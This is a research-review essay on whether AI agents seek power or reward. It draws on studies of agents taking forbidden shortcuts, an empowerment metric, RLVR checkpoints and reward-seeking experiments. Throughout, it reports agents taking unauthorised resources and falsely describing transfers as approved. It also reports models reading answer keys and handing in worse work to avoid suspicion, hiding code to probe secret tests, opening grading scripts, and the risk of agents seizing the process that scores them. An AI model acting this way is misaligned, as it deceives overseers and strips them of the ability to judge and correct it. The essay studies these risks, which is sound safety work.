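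The comparison between the 17 and the 1 is the most informative about a drive for control, because permission was the same in both conditions and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. An agent that valued extra resources for their own sake should have taken them whenever it was allowed to, but the agents almost never took resources they couldn't use. This is close to the test needed to evaluate the argument about intrinsic power-seeking, where extra power has no plausible use. The test wasn't very demanding, though, since the jobs were short and a few hundred credits may not be worth much to any agent.

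A model can pursue its task without breaking the rules. When the budget job had no legitimate solution, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took one.

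Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. This could be deception, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that a false report doesn't establish it. They found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against the user.

A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the jobs with the most shortcuts. When the official route was blocked, the agents took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when the agents had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Designers who want less of this behaviour should therefore make it easy for agents to report that they can't finish a job.

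### Estimating influence from transcripts

In tests like these, researchers have to decide beforehand which actions count as taking control. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, try to do without such a list by measuring how much influence an agent's actions have. They estimate effective empowerment, which is the average of

log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)].

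Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the agent's action, and *s\** is a state picked at random from later in the episode, with nearer states more likely to be picked. The ratio is the probability of the later state once we know the action, divided by its probability before we know it. If an agent on a web page is equally likely to click either of two links, and they lead to different parts of the site, each click carries log₂ (1/½) = 1 bit. If both links are broken and lead to the same error message, a click carries 0 bits.

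Counting states doesn't work well for text, because the same situation can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues use a neural network that turns each description into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They train it to tell which observation came later in a transcript when that observation is mixed with random ones from other transcripts. The network learns to do this both from the current observation alone and from the current observation together with the agent's action. The difference between its scores in the two cases is the estimate of the agent's influence.

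The estimates matched the true values well in a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate both, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Empowerment mostly rose with ability. In a gridworld, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when the researchers stopped asking the agents to reason step by step. In an airline customer-service test, it rose from 0.59 to 0.71 and then 0.74 with larger models in the same family. On simulated websites, it tracked success in three of four domains.

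A high empowerment score therefore usually reflects an agent's competence and doesn't measure its goals. An agent can also score high by varying its actions in ways that serve no purpose. On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with the task. In a retail test where all the models did very badly, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages.

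Song and colleagues also studied a possible sign of power-seeking by removing an agent's automatic login to a shop's administration site, so that it had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits when the agent entered valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The method identified the moment when the agent gained control of much more of the site, although nobody had labelled that moment as important.

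The agent needed the login for its task, however, and its instructions included the address of the page with the passwords, so the designers had intended this gain in options. The formula also measures how much difference an action makes, whether or not the agent gains from it. Suppose an agent logs in successfully nine times in ten and otherwise locks itself out permanently. The successful login carries log₂ (1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the lockout carries log₂ (1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. An alarm based on this quantity would be useful for finding turning points in a long transcript, but a person would still have to check whether the agent had gained or lost options at each one.

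### Does reinforcement learning strengthen these tendencies?

If training models to succeed gives them a drive for control, that drive should grow as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running its code. The researchers gave each version the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

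| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22% |
| End of RLVR | 12% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 responses lost this reasoning and 3 gained it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate for a larger version of the model also dropped, from 36% at the start to 22% at the end.

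The peak in the middle is less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at step 200. The researchers also limited the length of each response, so some of the later fall might have come from models reasoning for longer and running out of room. And a model that writes about evading shutdown might not actually do it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes every model more inclined to seek power.

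In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a tendency that did grow. They tested for *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores the model's work, will reward. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would behave differently.

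They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used documents because a model that reads about the grader in its prompt may suspect a test. Then they gave each copy a job it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, for versions of the model from early and late in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

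| Stage of o3's training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing raised a model's odds of breaking its promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. Without any of the documents, the copy from late in training still broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Across 14 coding tests, models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as the type of quotation mark. Their tendency to side with users over OpenAI's leadership, or the reverse, changed much less.

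Neither a drive for control nor simple task pursuit would explain a model's preference for one kind of quotation mark, since both kinds work equally well. Reward-seeking explains it easily. But the effect may depend on the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, the same family of models that Alparslan and colleagues used, and did not find the effect. Neither Olmo study gives reason to think that RLVR by itself produces reward-seekers or power-seekers.

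### Getting round restrictions for a better score

Models close to release have shown signs of reward-seeking too. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from one of Anthropic's 2026 reports on its own models, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model got round a restriction and took steps to avoid being caught, which is what people fear from a power-seeking agent. But it used the access only to improve its score, and there is no sign that it tried to keep the access.

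Anthropic also looked inside its models for signs that they were aware of being graded. A monitor detected such signs in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it indicates that the representation helped cause the behaviour.

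OpenAI's models behave similarly. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In tests for reward-seeking, copies of o3 searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of runs. These agents took control of files and information to improve their scores, which made it harder for people to judge their work.

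### When a means becomes an end

An agent that gains power only for its current task should stop when the task no longer requires it, but training might change this. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors call it *intrinsification* when an agent comes to want something for its own sake that it first wanted only as a means. For example, people first want money for what it can buy, and some come to want it for its own sake.

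Turner's hypothesis of intrinsic power-seeking is that agents trained on many tasks where gaining power helps may come to seek power for its own sake. An agent might take access because the task requires it or because it likes having access. The action is the same in both cases, so rewarding it can strengthen either motive. Turner compares this to sycophancy, where a model rewarded for answers people approve of may learn to agree with them instead of learning to be useful.

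The habit of buying a little spare computing capacity, mentioned earlier, would be a mild case. A serious one would be an agent that copies itself to another machine in case something happens to the original, and perhaps sincerely describes this as the best way to serve its user. Turner predicts that people will find it easier to steer agents towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that agents will seek power in unfamiliar situations, in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan.

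Whether training would teach an agent to seek power for its own sake depends largely on the penalty for taking power it doesn't need. If extra access adds 1 point on 300 of 1,000 training tasks, but taking it always subtracts 0.05 points, an agent that takes it on every task gains 300 − 50 = 250 points. An agent that takes it only when it helps gains 300 − 15 = 285, so training favours the second agent. Without the penalty, both gain 300 and training favours neither. Developers could therefore make the problem less likely by including many tasks where useless access lowers the score.

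Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' comparison of useful and useless shortcuts comes closest to testing Turner's second prediction. The result mostly goes against the prediction but doesn't rule out a weak preference for power. The first prediction still needs a test that compares how much training it takes to give a model a preference for power with how much it takes to give it a different preference.

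The work on reward-seeking suggests that models may be more likely to acquire reward as a final goal than control or self-preservation. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like the essay's.

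Variety in training tasks might favour reward-seeking over a drive for power, because every task has a reward but power helps with only some of them. Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks, ten of each of ten kinds, and a habit's odds rise by 10% each time it helps. A habit that suits one kind of task helps 10 times, so its odds grow by a factor of 2.6. If seeking power helps with three kinds, it helps 30 times and its odds grow by a factor of 17. Seeking reward helps all 100 times, so its odds grow by a factor of nearly 14,000. Even if it began a hundred times rarer than the other two, it would end up well ahead. Real training is more complicated, because habits interact and developers penalise some of them, but the calculation gives one reason why researchers have found clearer signs of reward-seeking than of a drive for power.

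A reward-seeker could still become dangerous. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that pursue a high score for its own sake from models that pursue it as a means, for instance to avoid being retrained or to gain influence later. Their measurements can't separate the two, because both kinds of model try to satisfy the grader while it is monitoring them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways in which even the aim of doing well in training and evaluations might lead to human disempowerment, and calls the analysis speculative. The most direct way would be for an agent to take over the process that scores it. People use that process to correct the agent, so they would lose one of their main ways to change its behavior.
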